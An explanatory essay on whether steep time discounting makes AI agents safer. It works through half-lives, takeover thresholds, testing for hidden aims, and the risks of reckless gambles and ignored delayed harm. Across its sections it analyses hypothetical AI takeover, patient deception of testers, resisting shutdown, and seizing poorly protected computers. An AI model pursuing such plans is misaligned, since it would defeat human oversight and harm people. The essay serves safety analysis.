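# Steep time discounting in AI agents and the risk of reckless behaviour

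## What discounting is and why steep discounting is proposed for AI

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people trade consumption today against consumption next year. Engineers use the same arithmetic to specify the goal of an artificial agent, a program that picks actions in pursuit of some measured reward. An agent that discounts steeply puts almost no weight on anything beyond the next few minutes or hours. Some of the most feared things an AI system might do, such as accumulating money and computing power or behaving well for months until nobody is watching, bring rewards only much later. Several people have therefore suggested designing AI agents to discount steeply. The worry is that such agents would also have little reason to avoid causing harm that arrives later.

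### The discounted sum

Suppose an agent expects a reward $r_0$ now, $r_1$ one step later, $r_2$ a step after that, and so on. It ranks its options by the discounted sum

$$V = f(0)\,r_0 + f(1)\,r_1 + f(2)\,r_2 + \dots$$

where $f$, the discount function, is the weight the agent gives to a reward as a function of its delay. Under exponential discounting (also called geometric) the weight shrinks by the same proportion for every equal stretch of delay. One number then fixes the whole function. This is the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's weight for each extra step of delay:

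$$V = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Sewanee's *Musings about willingness to wait* (2025) gives the example of a tennis fan choosing between a first-round match now, worth 100 units of enjoyment, a quarterfinal next year, worth 150, and a championship match in two years, worth 200. If the fan discounts by 10% a year, a factor of 0.9, the discounted values are 100, 135 and 162, and the fan waits for the championship. With a factor of 0.65, the values are 100, 97.5 and 84.5, and the fan takes the first-round match.

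The 35%-an-hour agent is an exponential discounter with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.65 per hour, so it values a reward one hour away at 0.65 of the same reward now. The figure comes from a forum post, aphyer's *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* (2021). The agent's half-life, the delay at which a reward counts half as much as the same reward now, is $\ln(1/2)/\ln\gamma$, or about 1.6 hours. Its effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the sum of all the weights, 1 + 0.65 + 0.4225 + ..., or about 2.86. The agent would therefore value one unit every hour forever, starting now, the same as about 2.86 units now.

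| | 0.65 an hour | 0.99 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 1.6 hours | 69 hours |
| Effective horizon | 2.9 hours | 100 hours |
| Weight of a reward a day away | 0.00003 | 0.79 |
| Weight of a reward a week away | 4 × 10⁻³² | 0.18 |

The word "horizon" is slightly misleading, because the weight on future rewards doesn't drop to zero there. For the agent that discounts at 35% an hour, 27% of the total weight still falls three or more hours away, and a large enough reward beyond the horizon can outweigh a small one before it.

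A discount factor copied from a proposal into a configuration file is meaningless without its step length. A factor of 0.99 gives a half-life of only 69 seconds if the agent takes one step a second, even though 0.99 looks patient. Changing the time unit doesn't affect preferences as long as the factor is converted to match. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (Rasmusen, 2008) converts a yearly factor of 0.96 into 0.9216 for two-year periods, which leaves the preferences unchanged. The half-life also stays the same under this kind of conversion, but the effective horizon changes slightly (in the running example, it is 2 hours 51 minutes with hourly steps and 2 hours 20 minutes with one-minute steps), so the half-life is the better number to quote.

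The phrase "discount rate" is also ambiguous. aphyer turns a rate of 35% into a factor of 0.65 by subtraction, and Sewanee does the same with 10%. Rasmusen follows the usual convention in economics, where a rate $\rho$ gives a factor of $1/(1+\rho)$, so 10% becomes 0.909 and 35% would become 0.74. At an hourly rate of 35%, the difference hardly matters over one hour, but over a week it changes the weight of a reward by a factor of more than three billion.

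Discounting is steep when its half-life is short compared with the time the agent's task takes, or the time the harm it could do takes. The agent that discounts at 35% an hour is patient enough for a five-minute job, since a reward five minutes away keeps 96% of its weight, but it gives almost no weight to a reward that comes at the end of a building project. Steepness is separate from the shape of the discount curve. Rasmusen points out that a person can be extremely impatient under ordinary exponential discounting, and that hyperbolic discounting, whose rate is high for short delays and falls for longer ones, causes problems unrelated to how impatient the person is.

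### Impatience, doubt and a training setting

People use the one word for three quite different things, and the safety proposal concerns only one of them.

An agent can care less about rewards just because they come later, which economists call pure time preference. No fact about the world explains this preference, so the agent will take a smaller reward today even when a larger one tomorrow is certain. People have long disagreed about whether humans ought to have such preferences. According to Rasmusen, most modern economists accept them in individuals, while most moral philosophers seem to regard them as illegitimate. The question is more practical for a designed agent, because somebody chooses the preference.

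An agent can also discount future rewards because it may not be around to receive them. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay about when donors should give their money away, bases a discount rate on the probability that the donor's resources become worthless through a global catastrophe, expropriation, or a drift in values that redirects the money. A donor who discounts for these reasons may care as much about people fifty years from now as about people today. A commenter on a companion essay, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, rightly observed that, apart from pure time preference, all the factors in the estimate seem to concern how well money turns into utility rather than how much future utility is worth.

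Impatience and a risk of shutdown are easy to confuse because they can produce the same sum. An agent with no impatience but a 35% chance each hour of being permanently shut down has an expected total reward of $r_0 + 0.65\,r_1 + 0.4225\,r_2 + \dots$, the same expression as before. As long as that risk stays fixed, it will make the same choices as an agent that discounts by 35% an hour. The two agents behave differently when they can change the risk. If the patient agent earns one unit an hour, cutting its hourly chance of shutdown from 35% to 1% raises the value of its future from 2.86 units to 100, so it would give up as much as 97 units now to make that cut. For the impatient agent facing the same 35% risk, removing the risk entirely raises the value of its future only from 1.73 units to 2.86. A designer who makes an agent short-sighted by threatening frequent shutdown therefore also gives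 it a strong motive to resist shutdown, while building the impatience into the reward leaves that motive weak.

In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, engineers commonly set the discount factor a little below 1 for technical reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. This keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and steadies learning by giving less weight to noisy estimates of distant rewards. The setting influences which behaviour training strengthens, but it need not become a preference of the finished agent, and the engineers who chose it often grade the agent on its undiscounted score. A factor of 0.99 in a training script is therefore weak evidence that the resulting system is either patient or impatient.

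Limited computing power can look like impatience too. A chess program that searches only a few moves ahead seems to ignore the distant future, but a win in fifty moves counts as much as a win in five. Its score for a position estimates what a longer search would find. On a faster computer the program searches further ahead, which an agent with a real time preference would have no reason to do.

### Where the proposal comes from

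An early version of the safety argument appeared in a forum exchange about discount rates in general. One participant asked another, who was comfortable with discounting, whether they had noticed that even with a rate of 1%, people with lower rates would end up determining almost the whole future. (Patient people save and reinvest, so their share compounds.) The other had noticed, and argued that AIs ought to be "hard-wired with a rather steep discount rate", because entities with very low rates are extremely hard to control through market incentives.

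The mechanism is simple enough. To invest is to give up reward now for more reward later, and an exponential discounter gains from this only if its resources grow faster per step than its discounting shrinks them. The 35%-an-hour agent needs a return of more than 54% an hour. Hardly any ordinary way of acquiring money or influence pays that well, so the agent spends what it has. The proposer expected such a machine to trade whatever chips came its way for amusements and for computronium, meaning matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. (Computing hardware is an odd item on a list of idle luxuries, since it is also what an ambitious machine would buy.)

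The critic objected that under market control, humans would soon have nothing left to bargain with, and that the conventional answer is to give the machine the right goals, which makes bargaining unnecessary. The critic also argued that the danger comes more from a machine's power than from its discounting. A machine more powerful than we are will probably get its way however it discounts, "so, its way had better be our way."

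I̶n̶ part the two were talking about different stages.

 

Steep discounting reduces an AI's incentive to seek power if gaining power takes time. It does not restrain an AI that is already powerful or can become powerful within one or two discounting half-lives. Trade with an AI works only while humans hold something it cannot take, and theft appeals to a very impatient AI because it is quick.

The proposer wanted trade anyway, because human desires change and people will want to steer their machines toward things nobody thought of when building them. Programming a machine and then letting it run is not control in the engineer's sense. Steering requires rewards and penalties that the machine cares about and only humans can provide. Simple approval might be enough. The machine should discount these rewards sharply, or it may put up with human displeasure now as part of a long plan to collect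 more rewards later. A small immediate reward strongly influences such an agent because large distant rewards count for almost nothing. But anyone who can offer an immediate reward can influence the agent, including people the designer never had in mind.

It also works only over short periods. A commenter on *Against discount rates*, a separate forum debate, described deals across time in which people in the present agree to invest for the future and people in the future agree to remember and revere them. The agent that discounts at 35% an hour would be useless as a partner in such a deal, because it gives almost no weight to a payment or a penalty due next week.

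Retellings often omit that the proposer did not want the machine to discount everything steeply. It was to discount human welfare at the same rate humans do. If it discounted human welfare faster, it could threaten people with a horrible future that it did not mind; if it discounted more slowly, it could threaten to postpone their gratification. This is a bargaining argument, but it contains the main objection to the simple version of the proposal. The critic replied that a machine that wants for humans what they want for themselves will mirror their time preferences without needing any of its own, and that a superintelligence hit with a stick will soon find a way to take the stick away. The proposer had no good answer to the second point. Short-range incentives work only if someone keeps control of them, and steep discounting does not provide that control.

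### From permanent design to testing method

Two later forum posts asked for much less. They would make an AI impatient only while people test it.

One of them suggested giving an AI a discounting half-life much shorter than a human's. Its example was the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips. Such a machine might know that a ten-minute phone call would start a plan to take over the world and make astronomical numbers of paperclips. But the plan would take half a year, so the machine would give those future paperclips almost no value. Since the call would also take time away from making paperclips today, the machine would carry on with ordinary production. Researchers could study a capable prototype in this condition and gradually lengthen the half-life as their confidence grew. However, one commenter pointed out that the machine would still start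 the plan if doing so didn't reduce current production at all, because the future paperclips would still have some value.

The 35%-an-hour agent comes from the other post, published under the pen name aphyer on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, on 16 November 2021 (archived at GreaterWrong, 2021). After warning that the subject was not their field, aphyer described a problem with testing AI. Suppose testers give a paperclip-making AI a chance to steal resources and make 10 extra paperclips, and it declines. Their precautions may have worked, or the AI may have reasoned that theft would get it switched off, whereas good behaviour would earn it enough trust to be able to turn the whole Earth into paperclips next week. The testers can't tell from its behaviour whether the precautions restrained it or it has bad goals and is being patient.

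At a discount rate of 35% an hour, the calculation reverses. By aphyer's estimate, a planet's worth of paperclips a week from now is worth less to the agent than 10 paperclips today, so it takes the 10 and reveals its aims to the testers. Steep discounting is meant to expose bad behaviour here, whereas in the half-life post it was meant to prevent the worst behaviour.

How much testers would learn from such a test is less clear. If the agent steals, they learn that its goals are bad or that the precautions have a hole. If it doesn't, they learn less, because an agent that won't spend a day looking for a weakness barely tests the precautions, and the patient system they eventually deploy might spend a month. Similarly, aphyer suggested that an agent this impatient may never develop the intelligence that worries the testers, because it may see no point in modelling its programmers or improving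 its own thinking when neither has an immediate benefit. The method also requires a way to give the AI a chosen utility function (the rule that scores outcomes). Even then, the agent might seize the clock that measures its delays and set it to minus infinity. And as one reader objected, people discount the future far less steeply than this, so anyone who wants an AI to deliver what people want will eventually have to remove the steep discounting.

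Another reader raised the most important objection, which is that the agent is indifferent to every long-term consequence of its actions, not just to how many paperclips it will have next month. It would accept a plan that makes a few paperclips immediately and destroys the universe tomorrow. Steep discounting may well make slow conquest and patient deception not worthwhile for the agent, but it still has to act in the short term. The question is what it will do instead, and how often it will be reckless, meaning that it takes an action with a high chance of failure or serious harm when a slower and safer one was available.

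## Calculating how steep the discounting must be

An agent discounts steeply enough to leave the world alone when delay shrinks the value of a takeover below the value of the ordinary work the agent would have to give up for it. Suppose a takeover would bring $R$ times as much reward as that work, it would take a time $T$, and the agent's half-life is $H$. In units of ordinary work today, the takeover is worth

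$$R \times 2^{-T/H}$$

and it stops paying once $T$ is longer than $H\log_2 R$.

### The two published estimates

The writer who proposed giving AI a very short half-life based an estimate of the value of a takeover on the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams. The writer added a couple of orders of magnitude because a machine that had taken over could also work undisturbed, making a takeover worth roughly 10³⁰ times as much as ordinary work. That is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so a takeover stops being worthwhile once it takes more than 100 half-lives. An AI with a half-life of one second would not attempt a takeover unless it could complete it in under 100 seconds.

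In *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, the 35%-an-hour agent chooses between 10 paperclips from stolen resources now and the 6 × 10²⁷ it could make from the Earth after a week of good behaviour. The present value of waiting is

$$6 \times 10^{27} \times 0.65^{168} \approx 0.00022$$

paperclips, so the agent takes the 10 and gives itself away.

The two estimates agree, since a week is about 104 of the agent's half-lives, just past the limit of 100. Even a prize of 10³⁰ paperclips a week away would be worth only 0.04 of a paperclip to the agent now.

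If the takeover took five days instead of seven, it would be worth about 210,000 paperclips now, and the agent would hide its aims and wait. The break-even point against 10 paperclips is just under six days, so the margin is only about a day. The size of the prize matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the calculation. A prize a thousand times larger adds ten half-lives, or 16 hours, to the break-even point. A designer therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of how quickly the agent could take over the Earth than of what the Earth is worth to it.

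aphyer's answer to the worry about faster takeovers was to raise the discount rate. That works on paper for any takeover time, but somebody has to supply the time, and neither writer explained how to estimate it.

### How long a takeover takes

According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, power is useful to an AI only if its horizon is long enough for a takeover plan to succeed and for the AI then to use the power for whatever it cares about. $T$ therefore runs until the reward arrives, which may be well after the agent gains control. This extra delay helps the designer if the reward is paperclips, because the agent would still have to build factories after taking over. aphyer's calculation favours takeover by assuming that all 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips arrive at once. If the reward is a number on a computer, there is no extra delay, because the agent could raise the number as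 soon as it controlled the computer.

A faster AI needs a shorter half-life. Suppose a one-week takeover consists of five days of planning and two days of physical work, and an upgrade makes the AI think ten times faster. The takeover then takes 60 hours, or about 37 half-lives for the agent that discounts at 35% an hour, and a prize of 10³⁰ has a present value of 6 × 10¹⁸. To deter the takeover, the designer would have to cut the half-life from 1.6 hours to 36 minutes. The designer could avoid resetting the half-life after every upgrade by defining it in steps of computation, so that it shortens automatically on faster hardware. But the agent would then also become less willing to wait for anything that hasn't sped up, including the people who check its work.

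A very fast takeover can pay even when the prize is small. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, modelled an agent that earns one unit of reward per step while humans have a probability $p$ of shutting it down at each step. The agent can give up one step's reward, pay a cost $C$, and remove the humans' control for good. Success is certain, and the agent's income afterwards is the same as before. All it gains is freedom from shutdown. With a discount factor $\gamma$, taking over is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) - C$ and cooperating is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. If the takeover has no extra cost, the agent prefers it when

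$$\gamma > \frac{1-\sqrt{p}}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{p}}$$

At a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the threshold is about 0.91, which corresponds to a half-life of about seven steps.

With steps of an hour, the 35%-an-hour agent passes this test unless the risk of shutdown is above 29% an hour. However, the model also assumes that the takeover takes one step. If the agent needs only a minute, its discount factor per step is 0.993, and a shutdown risk of about 0.3% an hour is enough to make taking over worthwhile. The agent is as impatient as before and isn't offered an enormous reward, but it gives up only a minute's work to protect the next few hours of work.

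### When resources grow faster than the agent discounts

A commenter on the half-life proposal objected that an agent can use power to get more power, perhaps faster than its discounting shrinks the reward.

Suppose the agent holds one unit of resources, which it can turn into one unit of reward now or leave to grow, doubling every $D$ hours. After $t$ hours it has $2^{t/D}$ units, and a reward at that delay has a weight of $2^{-t/H}$. The present value of waiting is the product of the two:

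$$2^{t/D} \times 2^{-t/H} = 2^{\,t\,(1/D \,-\, 1/H)}$$

If $D$ is longer than $H$, this falls with every hour of waiting, so the agent spends its resources at once. If $D$ is shorter than $H$, it rises, and the agent keeps investing for as long as growth continues. Without a ceiling it would never spend anything. With a ceiling of $K$ units, growth stops after $D\log_2 K$ hours, and the fully grown stock is worth

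$$K \times 2^{-(D\log_2 K)/H} = K^{\,1-D/H}$$

now. For $K = 10^{30}$ and a doubling time of half the half-life, that is 10¹⁵ units, so the agent would give up a great deal of immediate reward to protect its investment.

| Doubling time, in half-lives | Present value of growing to 10³⁰ units |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10⁻³⁰ |

The value of investing falls by a factor of a million as the doubling time rises from 10% below the half-life to 10% above it. Comparing the doubling time with the half-life is equivalent to using the 100-half-lives estimate. Growing from 1 unit to 10³⁰ takes about 100 doublings, which last longer than 100 half-lives exactly when one doubling lasts longer than one half-life.

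Published guesses put physical growth far below the discount rate of the 35%-an-hour agent, whose half-life is 1.6 hours. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast interview, the guest estimates that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double roughly once a year. *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure for fully automated robot factories, and predicts that microscopic robots could eventually copy themselves in a few days or weeks. One year is about 5,400 of the agent's half-lives, and three days is 45. Living things show that much faster copying is possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites duckweed, a floating plant that can double in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that can double in under ten minutes. Machines that multiplied as fast as that bacterium, and kept finding raw material, would grow much faster than the agent discounts.

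These figures may also be the wrong ones to compare, because a single agent can grow much faster than the economy by taking things that already exist. Suppose the 35%-an-hour agent could double its holdings every half hour by copying itself onto badly protected computers, up to a limit of a million. Reaching that limit would take about ten hours and be worth about 14,000 units now, so the agent would do it. Further growth would require building new computers, which would be too slow to be worthwhile, so the agent would then start making paperclips. Steep discounting would not have prevented it from taking over the million computers.

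The doubling time may change, so the calculation should use its average over the whole path. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls growth super-exponential when the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Suppose the first 20 doublings take two half-lives each and the next 80 take a quarter of a half-life each. All 100 doublings then take only 60 half-lives, so the result of investing one unit is worth about a trillion units now. An agent that foresees the acceleration will accept the slow start, even though a designer who measured only the initial growth rate would conclude that investing isn't worthwhile.

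The same work distinguishes doubling time from generation time, which is how long one turn of a feedback loop takes. A loop that doubles its input each turn, with turns of one second, has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples its input each turn, with turns of two seconds. Generation time matters for whether growth becomes infinite in finite time, but an exponential discounter values the two loops equally, so doubling time is the right figure to compare with the half-life.

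### Plans that steep discounting lets through

All of this assumes that the agent has to give something up to pursue power. The paperclip maximiser normally loses ten minutes of work by making the phone call that would start a six-month takeover. If it is waiting for a delivery of wire, it loses nothing by calling, so even a reward about 2,700 half-lives away (for the agent that discounts at 35% an hour) is reason enough to make the call.

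Computer arithmetic changes this only slightly. Ordinary double-precision numbers can't represent positive values smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, so a program that multiplies out the weights will round the weight of a reward more than about 72 days away to exactly zero. The agent is then indifferent to whether it makes the phone call, so it might still make it.

Short plans can also add up to a long one that nobody planned. The same commenter pointed out that a sequence of short plans, each meant to make as many paperclips as possible in the next few minutes, could still be dangerous. Suppose the 35%-an-hour agent can spend six minutes of every hour taking control of more machines, and that each time this permanently raises its hourly output by 10%. It gives up a tenth of an hour's output each time. After discounting, the extra output over the next two hours is worth 0.065 + 0.042, or 0.107 of an hour's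 output, which is already more than it gave up. The agent therefore does this every hour without looking more than two hours ahead, and after a week its hourly output is about nine million times what it was at the start.

This agent has reason to invest even though its output takes more than seven hours to double, much longer than the agent's half-life. Output grows slowly because the agent invests only a tenth of it, but that tenth returns 100% an hour, well above the 54% the agent needs. A designer should therefore compare the half-life with the return on what the agent sacrifices, which total growth can badly understate. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise allows that greedier agents might still accumulate short-term power. In one of its small worked examples, the move that gains the most power when the discount factor is near 0 differs from the move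 that gains the most when it is near 1. Steep discounting can thus change which kind of power an agent seeks while still leaving it a reason to seek power.

Huge but improbable rewards are harder to rule out, because discounting reduces only rewards that come late. If the agent sees one chance in 10²⁰ that some trick will deliver 10³⁰ paperclips within an hour, the trick is worth 6.5 billion paperclips to it now. The commenter's example was a one-in-a-million chance of using a galaxy's resources to send 10³⁰ paperclips back in time. The discount depends on when the paperclips arrive, so paperclips that arrive today count in full even if making them takes a million years. The commenter suggested hard-coding the agent to believe that time travel and unimaginably large universes are impossible. A utility function that levels off after a few paperclips would limit the value of these rewards more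 directly, and nobody would have to list every exotic possibility in advance.

### What work the agent can still do

The half-life that deters a takeover also determines which jobs the agent will take seriously. If a takeover worth 10³⁰ takes a time $T$, the longest half-life that deters it is about $T/100$. With that half-life, a reward after an eight-hour working day keeps the following weight:

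| Time a takeover needs | Longest half-life that deters it | Weight of a reward eight hours away |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 44 hours | 0.88 |
| One month | 7.2 hours | 0.46 |
| One week | 1.7 hours | 0.04 |
| One day | 14 minutes | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One hour | 36 seconds | 10⁻²⁴⁰ |

If a takeover needs six months, the designer can use discounting to deter it and still have an agent that values tomorrow's work. If it needs only a day, the discounting required will leave the agent good for little beyond answering questions and other jobs that take a few minutes. An agent with a short half-life will still take on long jobs when it has nothing else to do, since 4% of a reward is better than none, but it will drop them when something quicker comes along.

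Suppose the 35%-an-hour agent can either earn one unit of reward at the end of every hour from small tasks or work on a project that yields reward only when it is finished. It will choose an eight-hour project only if the project yields more than 56 units, seven times the total from small tasks over the same period. A 24-hour project would have to yield about 57,000 units, or 2,400 times as much as the small tasks. If the discounting had a half-life of 44 hours instead, a 24-hour project would need to yield only about a fifth more than the small tasks. Saklakov finds that a very short-sighted agent in the takeover model hardly ever confronts humans, but adds that it might be ineffective at long-term tasks.

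A hard cut-off, after which rewards count for nothing, would in principle leave more room for useful work than exponential discounting. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a model that cares only about its reward within one training episode, a period of behaviour that its trainers score as a unit. If no takeover is feasible for at least six months, a model with shorter episodes has no incentive to attempt one, however large the prize. The model could therefore work on projects lasting months, whereas an exponential discounter would need a half-life of under two days to have no incentive to attempt the same takeover.

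The cut-off has to hold in practice, though. *Scheming AIs* describes a model that wants the number recording its reward never to change, and so would have a reason to gain and keep power indefinitely, even though it earned the reward in a single episode. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes a hard cut-off for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and suggests timing it with a physical process that the AI can't alter, such as radioactive decay. The designer still needs to know how quickly a deceptive plan could succeed, because the cut-off must come before then.

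A supervisor can also get a steep discounter to complete long projects by splitting them into short steps and paying for each one. An agent that won't spend 24 hours on a project for a single payment at the end may do the same work for 24 hourly payments. The supervisor then has to judge every hour whether the latest work will help the finished project, because the agent gives almost no weight to finishing it.

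## Checking for a preference for fast, risky or destructive actions

Rewarding an agent for each short step gets long projects finished, but it doesn't make the agent careful in each step. The agent gives less weight to the results of a slow, safe method, to damage and to punishment the later they come, just as it does with a takeover. A designer who has chosen a discount half-life to rule out a slow takeover therefore also needs to know how it affects everyday choices between quick and careful methods.

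### When a gamble beats waiting

Suppose a prize is worth one unit and the agent can go after it in two ways. A gamble pays out immediately with probability $p$ and otherwise pays nothing. A safe method always pays, but only after a delay $T$. The gamble is worth $p$ now and the safe method is worth $\gamma^T$, so the agent gambles whenever

$$p > \gamma^T = 2^{-T/H}$$

Each half-life of delay in the safe method halves the lowest chance of success that the agent will accept from a gamble. If the safe method takes 24 hours, the agent that discounts by 35% an hour will take any immediate gamble with a chance above about 1 in 31,000. An agent that discounts by 1% an hour needs a chance above 79%. If the gamble takes time too, this minimum depends only on the difference between the two delays.

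This result depends on outcomes being uncertain. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a system in which every action has a known outcome and a route has zero value unless it reaches the goal safely. The best discounted value is then the discount factor raised to the number of steps on the fastest safe route. This is above zero exactly when a safe route exists, so discounting makes the agent prefer faster safe routes but never an unsafe one. When outcomes are uncertain, a fast route that usually fails can have a higher discounted value than a slower one that always works.

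A designer can use the same comparison to predict which precautions the agent will skip. A check that takes a time $t$ and raises the chance of success from $p$ to $q$ is worthwhile only if $q\gamma^t > p$. For the agent that discounts by 35% an hour, an hour-long check has to multiply the chance of success by more than about 1.54. If the unchecked method already works 65% of the time, even a perfect check isn't worth an hour's delay. A ten-minute check has to raise the chance by only about 7% of its current value, so the agent would still run many short tests.

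So far a failed gamble has cost the agent the prize and nothing more. If the agent could fall back on the safe method after failing, even a perfectly patient agent would try an instant gamble first. If failure also brings an immediate loss of $L$ units, the agent gambles only when

$$p > \frac{\gamma^T + L}{1 + L}$$

With a loss equal to the prize, the threshold for the agent that discounts at 35% an hour rises from 0.00003 to just over one half, and with a loss ten times the prize it rises to 0.91. A steep discounter can therefore be quite cautious about accidents that immediately reduce its reward.

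### Harm that arrives later

If an action earns one prize now but destroys 10,000 prizes a day later, the agent that discounts by 35% an hour counts the loss as only 0.32 of a prize, so it takes the action. It would hold back only if the loss reached about 31,000 prizes. The agent that discounts by 1% an hour counts the loss of 10,000 prizes as nearly 7,900.

A reader of *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* said that such an agent would let the universe be destroyed tomorrow. That is right for an agent with ordinary prospects. If the agent expects one unit an hour, everything it would receive from tomorrow onwards is worth about 0.00009 units to it now. But an agent that expected to collect 10³⁰ units tomorrow would protect the universe until then, because those units are still worth 3 × 10²⁵ after a day's discounting.

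These calculations assume that the harm affects the agent's reward. If a paperclip maximiser's reward gives no weight to people, harming them won't lower that reward, whether the harm happens now or next year and whatever the discount factor.

Discounting can also distort the score engineers use to judge safety. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a discounted safety value as the probability that no violation happens before an episode ends, where the episode continues after each step with a probability equal to the discount factor. With hourly steps and a factor of 0.65, a plan that is certain to cause a disaster at hour 24 scores 0.99997 out of 1, because the imagined episode has almost always ended by then. With a factor of 0.99, the same plan scores 0.21.

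One remedy is to discount rewards and harms differently. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) keeps separate estimates of future reward and future rule violations. It picks the action with the highest estimated reward from those with the fewest expected violations. For problems that end after a finite time, the work advises a discount factor of 1 for violations, so that distant but inevitable ones are not "artificially devalued".

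An agent that discounts rewards steeply but whose first priority is to minimise all future violations would care little about distant gains while still trying to prevent distant harm. But this gives the agent a long-term goal again, and it might spend months gaining control over anything that could cause a violation. Counting only the violations that follow from the agent's own actions would weaken this motive, but the designer would then need a reliable way to identify those violations.

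### Penalties and shutdown

The agent that discounts by 35% an hour loses 0.00009 units if it is shut down tomorrow, and would lose the same amount if the universe ended then. It loses only 2.86 units if it is shut down immediately, so no threat of shutdown will deter it from a theft worth three hours of output, even if it is certain to be caught. The agent that discounts by 1% an hour loses 100 units if it is shut down immediately and 79 if it is shut down a day later.

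*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) works out how large a penalty has to be to keep an agent away from unsafe actions. Its example is a car approaching a pedestrian. At some point the car is going too fast to stop in time, although it hasn't hit anyone yet. The paper calls such a state irrecoverable and assumes that a violation always follows within some number of steps $H^*$. For the car, $H^*$ is the time it takes to brake to a halt.

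In their model the agent's reward per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and after a violation it receives $-C$ at every step forever. At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward for $H^*$ steps before the penalty starts. At worst, a safe action earns the minimum reward forever. With both discounted totals multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to simplify them, the agent is sure to prefer the safe action if

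$$r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,(r_{\max} + C) < r_{\min}$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The penalty has to grow exponentially with the delay. With hourly steps and rewards between 0 and 1, it must exceed the following amounts:

| Hours between the unsafe action and the violation | Penalty per hour, factor 0.65 | Penalty per hour, factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
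| 1 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 73 | 0.11 |
| 24 | 31,000 | 0.27 |
| 168 | 2.7 × 10³¹ | 4.4 |

A designer could set the penalty in the reward function to 10³², which is large enough to account for harm a week away, but the same penalty would then apply to immediate violations. The agent that discounts at 35% an hour would give up all its ordinary rewards to avoid a one in 10³⁰ chance of an immediate violation, so it would probably do nothing useful.

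Faster punishment works much better than heavier punishment. To deter an agent that discounts by 35% an hour from stealing one unit now, a guaranteed fine has to exceed 1.54 units if it comes an hour later and 31,000 units if it comes a day later. If supervisors catch only one theft in ten, both figures are ten times higher. An automatic monitor that imposes a small fine within minutes can therefore deter the agent better than an investigation that ends in a very large one. But the monitor has to recognise the offence before the damage appears, which it can't do for harms nobody foresaw.

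### Using up things that would have lasted

A steep discounter also has little reason to preserve whatever produces its future rewards. Suppose an agent that discounts by 35% an hour runs a machine that will make one unit an hour forever if used carefully. Running it at double speed would wreck it after three hours. The agent values careful use at 2.86 units now and double speed at 2 + 1.3 + 0.845, or about 4.1, so it gives up an endless income for six units. An agent that discounts by 1% an hour would preserve the machine, because it values careful use at 100 units and double speed at 5.9.

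Resource economists have studied this choice since the 1970s. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, the mathematician Colin Clark (1973) asked when the sole owner of an animal population would profit most by killing all of it. Later writers have restated and disputed his result. It matters here because overfishing is usually blamed on the fish having no owner, yet Clark's owner has no rivals and can still profit most by driving the population to extinction.

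Ekeland, Sumaila and Pareja (2011), in *Sustainable fisheries management*, set out the standard model. The owner chooses a rate of harvest $h$ to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\,\bigl(P - c(x)\bigr)\,h\;dt \qquad\text{while}\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) - h$$

Here $x$ is the stock of fish, $f(x)$ is its natural growth, $P$ is the price of a fish, and $c(x)$ is the cost of catching one when the stock is $x$. The discount rate $\delta$ is the continuous version of the discount factor, $\delta = -\ln\gamma$. The owner should bring the stock as quickly as possible to the level at which

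$$f'(x) - \frac{c'(x)\,f(x)}{P - c(x)} = \delta$$

and keep it there. The left side is the return on leaving one more fish in the sea. It consists of the extra growth that the fish brings, plus the saving from fishing a denser stock. If no positive stock satisfies the equation because the return is always below $\delta$, the owner does best to catch everything as fast as possible.

Clark's result depends on two conditions. The first, according to Sinn (1982) in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, is that the price of the animal exceeds the cost of catching it even as the stock falls to zero. The second is that the discount rate is high enough relative to the species' maximum growth rate. Cropper (1988) adds in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that the result applies when the owner's net benefit is proportional to the harvest, so that the thousandth fish caught today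 is worth as much as the first.

The discount rate at which extinction becomes optimal for the owner depends on the cost of fishing. If every fish costs the same to catch, extinction is optimal once the discount rate reaches the population's maximum growth rate. Suppose a population grows by 5% a year when it is small and more slowly as it fills its habitat, in the usual S-shaped pattern. An owner who discounts at 1% a year keeps the stock at 40% of its natural maximum, one who discounts at 3% keeps it at 20%, and one who discounts at 5% keeps nothing. If fish get harder to catch as they become scarce, leaving some in the sea also keeps fishing costs down, so the discount rate has to be higher for extinction to be optimal. A discount rate of twice the maximum growth rate is always high enough if the cost of catching a fish stays below its price and rises ever more steeply as the stock shrinks.

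The agent that discounts the future by 35% an hour has a continuous discount rate of 0.43 an hour, about 75,000 times the growth rate of that population, so natural growth gives it no reason to spare any fishery, herd or forest.

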